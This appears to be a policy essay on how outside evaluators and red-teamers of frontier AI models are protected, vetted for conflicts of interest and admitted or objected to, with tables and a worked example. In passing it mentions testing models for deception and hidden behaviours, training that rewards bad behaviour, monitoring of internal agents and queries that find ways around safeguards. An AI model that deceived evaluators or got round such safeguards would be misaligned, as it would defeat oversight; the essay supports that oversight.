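*A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) described how terms of service discouraged research on models that were already on sale. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited the work needed to find vulnerabilities. The companies wrote these terms to deter malicious users, but could also use them to suspend a good-faith researcher's account or sue her. They disclosed little about how they enforced the terms and offered no formal appeal. A researcher who had annoyed a developer could therefore lose her access without the developer having to object to her by name.

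Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow established rules for reporting vulnerabilities. In the United States, this would limit lawsuits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer also promises not to close or restrict these researchers' accounts. Researchers need both commitments because a developer that has promised not to sue could still suspend the accounts they use for testing.

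Researchers can be difficult to distinguish from attackers who claim to be researchers. Companies such as Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" in their existing security research policies over whether someone had acted in good faith, which let each company decide disputes in which it was a party. Longpre and colleagues thought independent third parties could help review such cases, either in advance or after an unfair suspension.

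The proposal has had partial success. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its own safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The EU's Code of Practice now bars signatories from retaliating against evaluators who meet its conditions. Charnock and colleagues list a safe harbour for good-faith work within the agreed scope among the possible terms of a contract for embedded assessment. This safe harbour would protect only people the developer has already admitted. Where the Code does not apply, other researchers still depend on each company's current terms.

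If a developer's objection succeeds, a safe harbour still lets the evaluator test the public product after release and publish what she finds. It cannot give anyone access to an unreleased model or to a developer's internal systems.

### Rules on ownership, business and pay

The AI Evaluator Forum, the group of evaluation organisations behind the AEF-1 standard, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's pledge. Reuters counted more than 200 signatories by October. The letter sets three fixed exclusions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluation organisation, the organisation should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

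Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. If the Forum's conditions had been binding, Anthropic could not have appointed Accenture as its first embedded evaluator unless one of them gave up that business or somebody ruled that it was not "significant", a word the letter does not define.

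The conditions allow ordinary fees. Apollo Research generally charges a market rate for its evaluations, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. SecureBio asks some for-profit clients to cover its costs, takes no money for other assessments, and discloses in each public report whether it received funding. A stricter rule banning all payment by developers would leave more of the work to organisations with other funders. Koivula and Tlaie warn that many assessors are small and at risk of becoming dependent on the companies they evaluate. Until pooled funding exists, a ban on fees could therefore put some of them out of business.

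### Shares and cooling-off periods

The Forum's three exclusions apply to organisations. If an individual on the team owns shares in the developer, the letter covers her only through its general request that evaluators disclose and mitigate conflicts. Apollo Research is stricter and removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from that organisation's evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to hold direct financial stakes in companies they audit, and suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and holdings. Similarly, METR cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies.

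A rule against owning shares in the developer does not cover an evaluator who owns shares in a rival, and she may gain if her report delays the developer's model. Apollo's published rule would not clearly exclude her. The exclusion should therefore extend to holdings in competing developers. It should be limited to direct holdings, because several frontier developers belong to listed companies, and anyone with an ordinary pension fund may own a tiny part of them.

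Cooling-off periods restrict moves between jobs. Charnock and colleagues cite two American examples, both lasting one year. Certain senior bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank they have supervised, and senior audit staff may not move into senior financial posts at a client. The purpose is to stop an examiner from writing a mild report in the hope of a job. For AI evaluators, Charnock and colleagues would add a wait before joining one of the developer's competitors.

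These rules cover people leaving an examining body. They do not cover an engineer who leaves a developer and returns as its evaluator, although AI evaluators will often come from developers. She may have to judge systems she helped build or criticise friends' work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while someone else leads the audit. An engineer who knows how a company stores its monitoring records could then help the team find them without deciding whether the monitoring is good enough.

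American auditing also combines fixed exclusions with disclosure. Federal rules define the financial, employment and business relationships that impair an auditor's independence. A registered audit firm must also describe in writing any other relationship that might reasonably bear on its independence, both before it accepts an engagement and every year afterwards. The disclosures therefore cover relationships that the rules did not anticipate.

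### Serving two laboratories at once

Reuters reported in October 2026 that one measure under discussion to protect trade secrets would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The report relied on one unnamed person, who also mentioned having laboratory employees watch the embedded teams work.

The effect of such a bar depends on whether "evaluators" means people or organisations. METR has a team inside Anthropic and has agreed to assess an OpenAI training run. If the bar covered organisations, METR would have to give up one of these roles, and the public would lose a reviewer able to compare the two companies' practices. If it covered only individuals, METR could send different people to each company.

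The narrower version protects secrets only if colleagues do not share what they learn. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR tries to prevent such sharing for unreleased models. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can generate or see the model's outputs, and they work in a private copy of the code. Everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and by default calls the developer the "playful-panda lab". New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. This is METR's own account, but a developer could ask to inspect the measures before demanding that the whole organisation work for nobody else.

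Separating teams does not help when the same person works for both developers. When evaluators have deep access to training methods, barring individuals from working for both is reasonable and has little downside, because a full-time embedded evaluator has no time for a second laboratory. The bar mainly affects part-time specialists.

Evaluators who move from one developer to the next would also need a cooling-off period, which would be more burdensome. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. Suppose the six people embedded at Anthropic all come from that group, hand over to another six after six months, and must then wait six months before working inside a rival. From the first handover onwards, twelve of the 25 would be unavailable to other developers. The wait should therefore depend on what the evaluator saw, and someone who tested only a finished model may need none.

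### Five tests

The table compares objections for cause with the two kinds of ban that affect named people. It leaves out a refusal of all outside testing because there would be nobody to admit.

| Test | Conflict rules for every developer | Exclusions by nationality, employer or views | Objections for cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | High when a document shows the tie; lower for terms such as "significant" business | High for nationality and employer; low for views | Low until the decider has published some decisions |
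| Accuracy about the individual | Fair, since the tie creates a motive that some people would resist | Poor | Good if the decider receives reliable evidence |
| Room for retaliation | Small, unless the developer can create the disqualifying fact | Very large for views | Moderate, since the developer needs a reason that survives scrutiny |
| Delay | Little, once candidates have declared their ties | Little | Days or more for each contested name |
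| Effect on the pool | Small if people can end the tie | Large, and lasting for nationality | Usually one person at a time |

A ban offers more certainty, but case-by-case objections can be more accurate and leave a larger pool of evaluators. Suppose twelve people are qualified to review a developer's training methods. Seven have worked at a frontier developer, and one of them would leak secrets or slant her findings. A ban on former laboratory staff excludes all seven. Under an objection procedure, the developer objects to all seven, and the decider has a 70% chance of excluding the unsuitable person and a 10% chance of wrongly excluding each of the others. The procedure excludes an average of 0.6 suitable evaluators, compared with six under the ban, but it has a 30% chance of admitting the unsuitable one.

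If *L* is the harm from admitting the unsuitable person and *C* is the harm from losing a suitable one, the ban causes 6*C* of harm and the objections cause 0.6*C* + 0.3*L*. The ban is better only when *L* is more than 18 times *C*. The threshold falls if the decider is poor at spotting unsuitable people. A ban also becomes more attractive if suitable candidates can easily get rid of the tie, as they often can with shares but never with past employment, because *C* is then small.

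#### The case for bans

Evaluators can plan around a blanket ban they know about in advance. A researcher can sell her shares before applying, and an organisation can turn down a consultancy that would disqualify it. Under case-by-case objections, they might not learn that a financial tie matters until the developer objects to it, when the release date may be close.

Fixed rules also leave less to bargain over. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. If rules settle who is eligible, an organisation does not also have to ask the company it is examining to admit each colleague as a favour.

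A blanket ban is harder to use against a particular critic than a case-by-case objection, because it also excludes everyone else with the same tie to the developer. This protection fails when the developer can create the tie on its own. If the rules barred anyone involved in a lawsuit with the developer, the developer could exclude a critic by suing her. A ban on former employees has the same weakness, because the developer could dismiss a critic who works for it.

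#### The case for objections

The argument for judging people individually starts from the shortage of qualified evaluators. People who understand how a frontier developer trains its models often learned this by working at one. Charnock and colleagues argue that, because of the shortage, excluding everyone with prior connections to a frontier developer would probably be impractical and undesirable. They therefore think proportionate disclosure and management of conflicts of interest are likely to be particularly important.

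They do not estimate how many qualified people have such ties, so the size of the loss is uncertain. In the example above, the exclusion would leave five of the twelve candidates. A developer with two peremptory objections could then choose the whole team of three, so a ban meant to guarantee independence would increase the developer's control. By contrast, if two of the seven excluded candidates had left the developer within the past year, a one-year cooling-off period would exclude only those two and leave ten. Charnock and colleagues therefore make a strong argument against a ban on any past connection, but it does not rule out short waits after recent employment.

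### Three candidates

#### A former employee with unsold shares

An engineer who left the developer eight months ago might still hold $2 million of its shares, which she cannot yet sell. A harsh report that lowered their value by 5% would cost her $100,000. A blanket ban on shareholders handles this case better than case-by-case objections, because the developer would have no motive to object to an evaluator who has a financial reason to be lenient. Nobody needs to prove that the shares would influence her, and she can become eligible once she sells them.

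Her past employment is a separate issue that will remain after the sale. If she built the monitoring system under review, she should not judge it, but she might be an excellent choice to examine biological risks. Whoever decides on the objection can treat those tasks separately, whereas a lifetime ban on former staff would waste what she knows.

#### A researcher who has criticised the developer

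No fixed rule should exclude a researcher who has written that the developer's last safety report left out failed tests and has named those tests. A ban on critics would exclude people for having looked closely and discourage everyone else from writing strong criticism. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to bring in evaluators with differing viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements, which would be impossible if critics were ineligible.

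An objection for cause handles her case well if the rules state that criticism alone is not a cause. The developer's objection could still succeed with better evidence. A promise to oppose its next release whatever the tests found would give the decider reason to think she had already reached her conclusion, and a record of publishing confidential material would also count against her. Her employer can reduce the remaining concern. METR, for example, lets its staff make specific criticisms of developers based on public information but asks them to avoid sweeping statements about a laboratory.

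The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 fall under both of these cases. According to Mowshowitz, they have since argued publicly that the terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. A one-year ban on former employees would keep all three from evaluating OpenAI until late 2027, and OpenAI would have triggered the ban by dismissing them. Under an objection for cause, the company would have to show that they had shared information improperly, and they could reply. Whoever rules on the objection might well uphold it, but only after examining the disputed question of whether they had done so, which a blanket ban would not require.

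#### A national of a rival state who asks for the weights

The hardest case for both approaches is an evaluator who is a citizen of a state that competes with the developer's own and who wants white-box access to test for hidden behaviours. The loss from stolen weights could be enormous and permanent. An objection for cause might fail because the evidence is secret, or because there is none until a foreign intelligence service puts pressure on the evaluator's family.

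Nationality is still a poor test of who would steal. Suppose that one in every 200 such applicants would pass on the weights, and that the decider is as reliable as in the earlier example. Excluding them all is then better only if one theft is about 600 times as harmful as losing one suitable evaluator. Some people would accept that figure for the weights of a leading model. But the ban doesn't stop thieves of other nationalities. An evaluator who works through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers may also never hold a copy.

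The best rule is a fixed security check for everyone who would have that access, whatever their nationality. A candidate whom the checkers cannot clear does not get it, though she might still do black-box tests with filters on. The developer can object for cause if it has evidence about her in particular, such as undisclosed work for a foreign military laboratory. If an export law forbids giving her access, the developer must obey it, and a decider cannot overrule it. SecureBio, for instance, takes legal advice on complying with export controls. When a law does forbid access, the developer should identify the law and the access it covers, so that a legal limit on weights is not used to exclude her from everything.

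### A short list with objections for cause

None of the three candidates calls for a choice between bans and objections alone. A workable rule would have a short list of fixed exclusions and leave everything else to objections for cause. The list could contain:

- organisations that a frontier developer owns or governs, or that have other significant business with one;
- payment that depends on the findings;
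- individuals with direct financial stakes in the developer or a competitor;
- individuals currently working for another developer, or embedded at one, when the evaluation would expose training methods or similar secrets;
- anyone who has not passed the security check required of all candidates for that level of access.

Each item depends on facts that candidate evaluators can declare, and a developer cannot create most of these facts without the evaluator's cooperation. However, if the developer runs the security check, it could create a failure on its own, so an outside body should run the check or at least review any failure.

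The list might exclude two of the twelve candidates in the example, one shareholder and one person now embedded at a competitor. If the decider then upheld one objection, nine would remain, compared with five under a ban on anyone with laboratory experience. The shareholder could become eligible again after selling her shares.

The arrangements of 2026 are a harder test of the list. It would exclude Accenture, as the Forum's conditions would. It would allow METR, because METR's free computing power does not formally depend on its findings, though a rival evaluator could still object that the benefit was too large. The list would not have excluded Goodfire while OpenAI was reportedly considering buying it. An evaluator in takeover talks has a reason to please the buyer, but no developer owns it yet and the talks may be secret. Candidates should therefore have to declare such talks, and someone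 other than the developer must be able to object.

Developers should not be able to waive conflict-of-interest rules themselves, because this could defeat the rules' purpose. A developer would overlook conflicts that make an evaluator lenient and insist on those that keep out a critic. If a specialist is irreplaceable, the neutral decider can permit an exception, limit the specialist to a narrow task and publish the reason.

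Another danger is that developers will press for a longer list of bans. A developer that objects to an evaluator who once advised a competitor, and loses, may ask for a permanent ban on all such people. Whoever maintains the list should consider additions only between evaluations, and should first count how many qualified people each addition would exclude from each kind of task.

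## How to run an objection from notice to decision

Fixed exclusions keep out evaluators with clear ties, such as shares in the developer, but a developer may have a good reason to object to someone they don't cover. The objection then needs a ruling within days, because outside evaluators often have only a couple of weeks to test a model. There seems to be no complete procedure for making such rulings in AI. The closest proposal is the binding arbitration authority that Kalkar and colleagues put forward in November 2026.

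### The arbitration authority and its limits

This neutral authority would settle disputes over information. An evaluator that needs information its plan did not list records the request, the reason and the effect on the assessment. If the two sides cannot agree on an alternative, the authority rules, seeing only the parts of the record that concern the dispute. If information is still missing at the end, the evaluator reports what it could not assess. Insufficient evidence is a valid result, so a company cannot get a pass by withholding documents.

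Kalkar and colleagues say much less about disputes over who does the evaluating. They would let a company challenge an assignment on limited grounds, but they do not specify who rules on the challenge, how quickly, or whether work starts in the meantime. They also do not mention challenges to individual members of staff. A committee would oversee assignments, and its members would serve fixed terms and step aside when they have a conflict of interest. If the committee also heard the challenges, it would be judging its own choices. The arbitration authority could hear them instead, but its procedure would have to change.

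An objection to a person looks like a yes-or-no question unless the rules list lesser remedies, as redaction often is for a disputed document. The deadline also has to be shorter, because an evaluator waiting for admission cannot work at all, while one waiting for a document can usually get on with other tests. She has a reputation and private finances to protect, and she needs a chance to answer the developer's allegations. A report can name a missing document, but if she is excluded, her colleagues may not know what she would have found, so the decider has to ask which tests depend on her before ruling.

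### An approved roster

Whoever appoints the evaluators, whether a regulator, a fund or an evaluation organisation, can settle many objections in advance by keeping a roster of approved people. Each person should be approved for particular tasks. Kalkar and colleagues similarly propose designating organisations for defined categories of work, so that one qualified to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically assess cyber capabilities. Approval should also include security checks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British think tank RUSI, recommends screening personnel and assessing an evaluator's security before granting access.

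A roster of organisations takes less work to maintain than a roster of individuals and lets each organisation choose its staff late, but developers then can't object to individuals until the last days before an evaluation. With a roster of individuals, questions about past employment and security only have to be settled once. Listing organisations is probably enough for black-box tests, while work on model internals, training methods or live systems justifies listing individuals.

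Developers could have 30 days to object to a new entry on the roster, as states do with chemical weapons inspectors. After that, they could object only over new facts, or over facts that matter only for a particular assignment. One drawback is that developers would have plenty of time to study evaluators' past reports and work out who is strict. That matters less if developers need a valid reason to exclude anyone. The roster should also open to newcomers on fixed dates, or it will protect established organisations from competition.

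### Notice and the deadline

The formal procedure begins on day 0, when the appointing body sends the developer a notice naming the evaluation team. For each evaluator, the notice includes her task, the exact permissions she will have, and a signed conflict-of-interest statement. It should also name two or three reserves, so that the developer has to raise any objection to them at the same time. If an evaluator drops out, the appointing body can then draw a qualified reserve by lot without opening a second round of objections.

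The conflict statement should cover current and recent employers and clients, shareholdings, and any talks about a job or a takeover. It should also cover immediate family, since Kalkar and colleagues endorse excluding anyone whose close relative directly holds shares in the company under evaluation. Finally, it should list who will do which work. Brundage and colleagues apply their bar on such shares only to lead auditors, but they point out that a lead could be a front for a subcontractor who does everything.

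An evaluation organisation should declare how much of its income comes from any one developer. In financial auditing, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client. Brundage and colleagues think the level may need to be higher for AI, because there are few frontier developers to work for.

The developer then has five days to object. Silence counts as consent, so the developer cannot block an evaluator by not replying. Five days is short, but the developer has already had the roster for a month. If someone's conflict statement is found to be incomplete, the five days should restart for that person only.

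An objection should identify the person, the ground, the evidence and the permission that causes the problem. It should also propose a safeguard or explain why none would be enough. The developer has to raise every ground it knows of in the same objection. Otherwise it could lose an objection about security on day 10 and file another about competence on day 11.

### Admissible and inadmissible grounds

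| Ground | What the developer has to show | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A past breach, failed check or similar fact that makes this person riskier than another qualified evaluator, even with safeguards | The material is sensitive |
| Financial conflict | A stake or payment, hers or a close relative's, whose value her findings could affect | A pension fund that owns a small part of many companies |
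| Tie to a rival | Current or recent work through which a competitor could use what she learns in this task | Any past job at another developer |
| Lack of competence | A specified part of the task that neither she nor anyone else on the team can do | She uses methods the developer would not have chosen |

Competence is the easiest of these grounds to apply too broadly. Few people have experience with a developer's internal systems, so a developer could call almost any outsider unqualified. But an incompetent evaluator can harm the developer by raising a false alarm shortly before a release. The decider should therefore judge the team as a whole, and consider adding a specialist before removing anyone.

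An evaluator's past criticism and expected findings should be inadmissible as grounds for objection. Kalkar and colleagues want neutral evaluators, meaning ones who may have views about AI but whose views must not settle the findings in advance. They concede that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which is a good reason to keep whoever decides the objection from guessing at them. Only evidence that the evaluator has already committed to a result should count.

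Many objections will mix good and bad grounds. A developer may complain that a researcher attacks it in the press and that she also advises a competitor. The decider should disregard the press articles and examine the advisory work. It helps to check whether the developer has accepted other evaluators who do similar work for competitors. If it has, the articles are probably the real reason for the objection.

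### Proof and confidential evidence

How sure the decider should be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate is unsuitable, *L* the harm from admitting her if she is, and *C* the harm from losing her if she is not. Excluding her is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

If a leak would be nine times as harmful as losing a good evaluator, a 10% chance of a leak is enough to justify excluding her. If safeguards reduce the possible harm from a leak until it equals the harm of losing her, the chance has to exceed 50%. Safeguards therefore raise the probability of a leak needed to justify exclusion, as well as lowering the risk.

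Taken alone, this formula would let vague suspicion decide cases involving deep access. A better rule would require the developer to prove that the underlying facts are more likely true than not, for example that the evaluator has a current contract with a rival. The decider would then judge how much risk those facts create. The developer shouldn't have to prove that the evaluator will leak anything, because nobody could prove that.

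The candidate often has the best evidence. A developer may know that a candidate visited a competitor's office but be unable to see her contract. The decider should be able to require her to produce it, and should show the developer only the conclusion. If she refuses, the decider may assume that the alleged tie exists.

A developer's own evidence may also be secret. For example, the developer may object to an evaluator because she once disclosed a flaw in an unreleased model. The decider should read all the evidence, and the evaluator should receive a summary detailed enough for her to respond. If the developer won't allow even a summary, she can't answer the accusation, so the decider could use the evidence to restrict her access but not to exclude her.

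The decider's files will contain trade secrets and details of personal finances, and a court might demand them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts for embedded assessment include steps for responding to legal demands, such as notifying the developer where the law allows and seeking a protective order. The decider needs the same terms, plus a requirement to notify the evaluator.

### Who could decide now

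No arbitration authority of the kind Kalkar and colleagues describe exists yet. Brundage and colleagues suggest that disputes between auditors and companies could eventually go to an oversight body modelled on the US board that supervises the auditors of listed companies. Many of the new body's board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove them. Creating the body would probably require legislation.

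Charnock and colleagues name two existing internal oversight bodies, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as places to take serious findings that management has not dealt with. Each could also review its own company's objections before they are filed, and might stop weak ones, but someone outside the company should make the final decision.

A government institute is more independent and understands the technology. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. But because it tests models itself, it could have to rule on objections to its own staff or to organisations that do similar work. The body that appointed the evaluator could decide fastest, but it would be defending its own choice.

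The most practical option for now is a private arbitrator whom the developer and the evaluation organisation name in their contract, together with a deputy and a security adviser. If they cannot agree on a name, an outside arbitration institution picks one. The two sides have to settle these appointments before the notice of names, because once they are disputing an evaluator, they will also disagree about who should decide the objection.

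The arbitrator needs a fixed term and a fee that doesn't depend on the ruling. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, is a useful precedent. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, a separate trust holds the members' contracts, and trustees must consent before anyone ends one. The trust still relies on Meta for money. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund to pay for appeals in their own system. Under a private contract, the developer could pay a fixed sum in advance. A loser-pays rule would discourage small non-profits from defending their staff.

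A contract cannot stop a developer from walking away after it loses an objection, but it can discourage this by specifying in advance what the evaluators will publish. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, in line with financial auditing standards. If a developer refuses access to an evaluator whom the arbitrator has admitted, her colleagues could report that they could not confirm the safety claims she was going to test.

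### Remedies, replacements and the record

The decider should choose the mildest remedy that deals with the risk, and exclude the evaluator only if nothing milder would. For a small financial tie, disclosure in the final report may be enough. For a security concern, the decider can require supervision, company equipment or fewer permissions. For a tie to a rival, the decider can move the evaluator to another task.

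Hurel and colleagues rate how dangerous each type of access is for each of the main security risks, which can help with decisions about permissions. They rate permission to alter a model's internals as the riskiest overall, and queries and evaluation results as the least risky. For model theft, they rate reading the internals as high risk and sending queries as medium. But they rate queries as high risk for finding ways around a model's safeguards, so a careless evaluator can still do harm without access to the weights. The ratings are indicative and come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, in a project that Google supported.

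The same report makes the developer responsible for every technical control it lists, including automatic expiry of credentials and environments that prevent export. It treats most procedural controls and all contractual controls as joint duties. A developer that has not set up a technical control should therefore not be able to cite its absence as a reason to object to a candidate.

Lesser remedies also have drawbacks. Tests can still work under supervision. Channel NewsAsia reported that METR and Redwood researchers found several new vulnerabilities at OpenAI while accompanied by company staff. But Charnock and colleagues warn that escorts can slow a review, and an employee may say less with an escort in the room. Each ruling should therefore state which tests the remedy makes harder or impossible.

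If the decider excludes an evaluator, the appointing body draws a replacement from the reserves qualified for that evaluator's task. The developer has no say in the draw. Leaving the seat empty should be a last resort, because it would reward the developer for objecting by shrinking the team.

The final report should include the number of objections, the ground and outcome of each, the days lost and the tests that nobody could run. Brundage and colleagues want companies' responses in the audit record so that readers can see what the companies objected to and how auditors dealt with it. The public record should name a researcher only if she agrees, because an unfounded security allegation could harm her reputation for years. Anonymous summaries of the rulings would still show future candidates and developers what counts as a valid objection.

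### Urgent incidents

A ten-day procedure is too slow for an incident. After the attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which is less time than the procedure would have taken. Evidence is also lost during a delay, because companies overwrite logs and shut down models.

Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on events that trigger a review, such as a serious incident or the failure of a safety control. The developer should approve an incident team at the same time. When a trigger occurs, the developer would have 24 hours to object, and only over a new security concern, a new conflict of interest or a legal bar. The decider would rule within another 48 hours. In the meantime, the evaluator could start on undisputed material, and the developer would have to preserve all logs and the model.

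If an evaluator is admitted before anyone rules on the objection, an unsuitable person may see something she should not. The roster's security checks reduce this risk but don't remove it. Waiting the three days is safer for the most sensitive material, such as weights.

Accepting a pool of evaluators in advance also makes surprise visits possible. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may need time for vetting and equipment before evaluators arrive, which makes unannounced reviews difficult. If the developer has already accepted the pool, it can prepare for everyone in it without knowing who will come or when.

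### Facts discovered after admission

A developer may learn in week three that an evaluator has been negotiating for a job with its main competitor. The developer should then have five days to object, and should state how and when it found out. The evaluator would keep working until the ruling, but the decider could suspend the disputed permission on the day of the objection.

If the developer detects a theft in progress, it must be able to cut the evaluator's access at once. It should then notify the decider within 24 hours and restore access if the decider finds no good reason for the cut. Without that duty, developers would soon use the emergency power to remove people without a hearing.

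If an evaluator is removed over a conflict, a colleague without the conflict should check the work she has finished and rerun the most important tests. Findings that hold up should stay in the report. Otherwise, a developer could get rid of an unwelcome result by discovering a conflict involving the person who produced it.

### A worked example

This example is invented. A public body plans to examine a new model with a team of six, and testing will run from day 6 to day 33. With six people working 28 days each, that makes 168 evaluator-days. On day 0, the body sends the developer the following names:

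- Ada tests what the model knows about dangerous biology.
- Bruno examines the monitoring of internal agents.
- Carla reads the training code to see whether it rewards bad behaviour.
- Dev looks for deception with private tests that he shares with nobody.
- Elif searches the model's internals for hidden behaviours and has asked for the weights. She is the only person on the roster with this skill.
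- Farid reads incident records and interviews staff.

By day 5 the developer has objected to three of the evaluators. Carla declared shares in a small start-up, but a rival developer has since bought it, so she now holds shares in the rival and cannot sell them for six months. The appointing body had missed the purchase. Dev once published an article accusing the developer of leaving failed tests out of a safety report. A thief stole Elif's unencrypted laptop last year, with another client's files on it.

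The decider rules on day 10. It replaces Carla because her shares could gain value from a damaging report and she cannot get rid of them in time. It rejects the objection to Dev because the developer has offered only the article. It grants Elif access on a company computer, through an interface that shows her the model's activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Ada, Bruno and Farid have been working since day 6. Dev and Elif start on day 11 and lose five days each. Carla's replacement, a reserve, needs until day 13 to set up and loses seven days. The total loss is 17 evaluator-days, or about 10%.

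#### The same team under an approval right

Now suppose the developer must approve every evaluator. It turns down Carla, Dev and Elif on day 5 without giving reasons. The public body proposes three others on day 7. On day 12 the developer accepts two and refuses the third, who has also criticised it. It accepts a fourth person on day 19. Each replacement needs three days to set up, so two start on day 15 and the last on day 22. The team loses 34 evaluator-days as a result. Nobody on the new team can run Dev's tests or examine the internals.

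#### The same team under peremptory objections

Suppose instead that the developer may strike two people without giving reasons and has no other right to object. It strikes Carla and Dev. Two reserves start on day 8, so the evaluation loses only four evaluator-days. But the developer has no strike left for Elif, and nobody can order a lesser remedy, so she gets the weights she asked for. If it had struck Carla and Elif, Dev's tests would have gone ahead and nobody could have examined the internals.

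| Procedure | Who is admitted | Evaluator-days lost | What nobody can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection for cause | Ada, Bruno, Dev, Elif without the weights, Farid, one replacement | 17 | Hidden behaviours that appear only when someone alters the weights |
| Approval right | Ada, Bruno, Farid, three people the developer accepted | 34 | Deception with Dev's private tests; anything in the internals |
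| Two peremptory objections | Ada, Bruno, Elif with the weights, Farid, two replacements | 4 | Deception with Dev's private tests |

Peremptory objections are by far the fastest option, and a public body with only two weeks for testing might reasonably prefer them. But in this case they protect the developer's weights less well than a ruling does, and they also remove the developer's critic. The ruling loses 13 more evaluator-days than peremptory objections do. The public body could recover most of them by letting Dev and Elif start on day 6 with black-box access, which would leave only the seven days lost over Carla. Sending the notice a week earlier would save those too.

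The comparison assumes a developer that wants to avoid criticism. A developer that used an approval right only against real risks would have admitted Dev, and might have offered Elif the same terms as the decider did. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has rejected a critic under the approval right that Mother Jones reported. Under an approval right, however, outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal is honest or self-serving.

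### Signs of abuse

Developers should feel free to bring doubtful cases, because losing an objection is not abuse. Abuse is easier to detect from patterns across several evaluations than from any one ruling, so the appointing body has to keep comparable records from the start.

| Sign | Record that would reveal it | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Objections cluster on critics | Everyone named in each notice, who drew an objection, and who had criticised the developer beforehand | The critics share a real conflict, such as the same former employer |
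| Objections arrive late | Date on which the developer learned the fact, set against the dates of draft findings | The fact was hidden |
| The developer refuses one replacement after another | Names refused for each seat, with the rulings | Most qualified people work for rivals |
| Access shrinks after a ruling | Permissions listed in the notice, set against those active each day | Engineers closed a security hole |
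| An evaluator conceals a conflict | Signed statements, checked against share registers, client lists and later jobs | She did not know of a relative's shares |
| A conflicted subcontractor does the lead's work | Access logs for each person and signatures on each finding | The lead fell ill |
| An evaluation organisation objects to a competitor to win its work | Objections by organisations, set against who received the assignment | The conflict was real |

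A simple calculation can show whether a cluster is likely to be chance. Suppose that five of the 20 people on a roster have criticised a developer, and that it objects to four people, three of them critics. If it had picked four people at random, the probability of picking at least three critics would be 155/4,845, or about 3%. That is a reason to look more closely but not proof, because critics may differ from the others in relevant ways. The pattern is probably harmless if the decider upheld all four objections, but the developer has more to explain if the decider rejected the three against critics.

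Narrowed access is the hardest sign for outsiders to see. A developer that fails to exclude Dev can still give him a slower connection, an older checkpoint or staff who are always busy. If the notice lists the permissions and the evaluator records each day which of them work, the decider can compare the two in an hour. The decider should treat an unexplained reduction after a ruling as a breach of that ruling.

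When a developer abuses the procedure, the penalty should be a limit on its right to object, since a fine would mean little to a company that spends billions on computing power. The decider could shorten the developer's deadline next time, or let the appointing body fill seats without hearing from the developer except on security.

Evaluators need equally firm rules, because a developer that catches one hiding a conflict will have reason to trust the next one less. Kalkar and colleagues propose withdrawing designation from evaluators that mishandle proprietary information, with further legal consequences. A deliberately false conflict statement should be treated similarly, and everyone who knew about it should be removed from the roster. An honest omission should lead to a correction and a new five-day period for objections. To judge whether an omission was deliberate, the decider can ask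 what the staff member gained by leaving the fact out and whether she had declared it elsewhere. The developer must also say when it first knew. If it had known about her consultancy since day 3 but raised it only after reading her draft, the decider should punish her for concealing it and still publish the findings that her colleagues can confirm.
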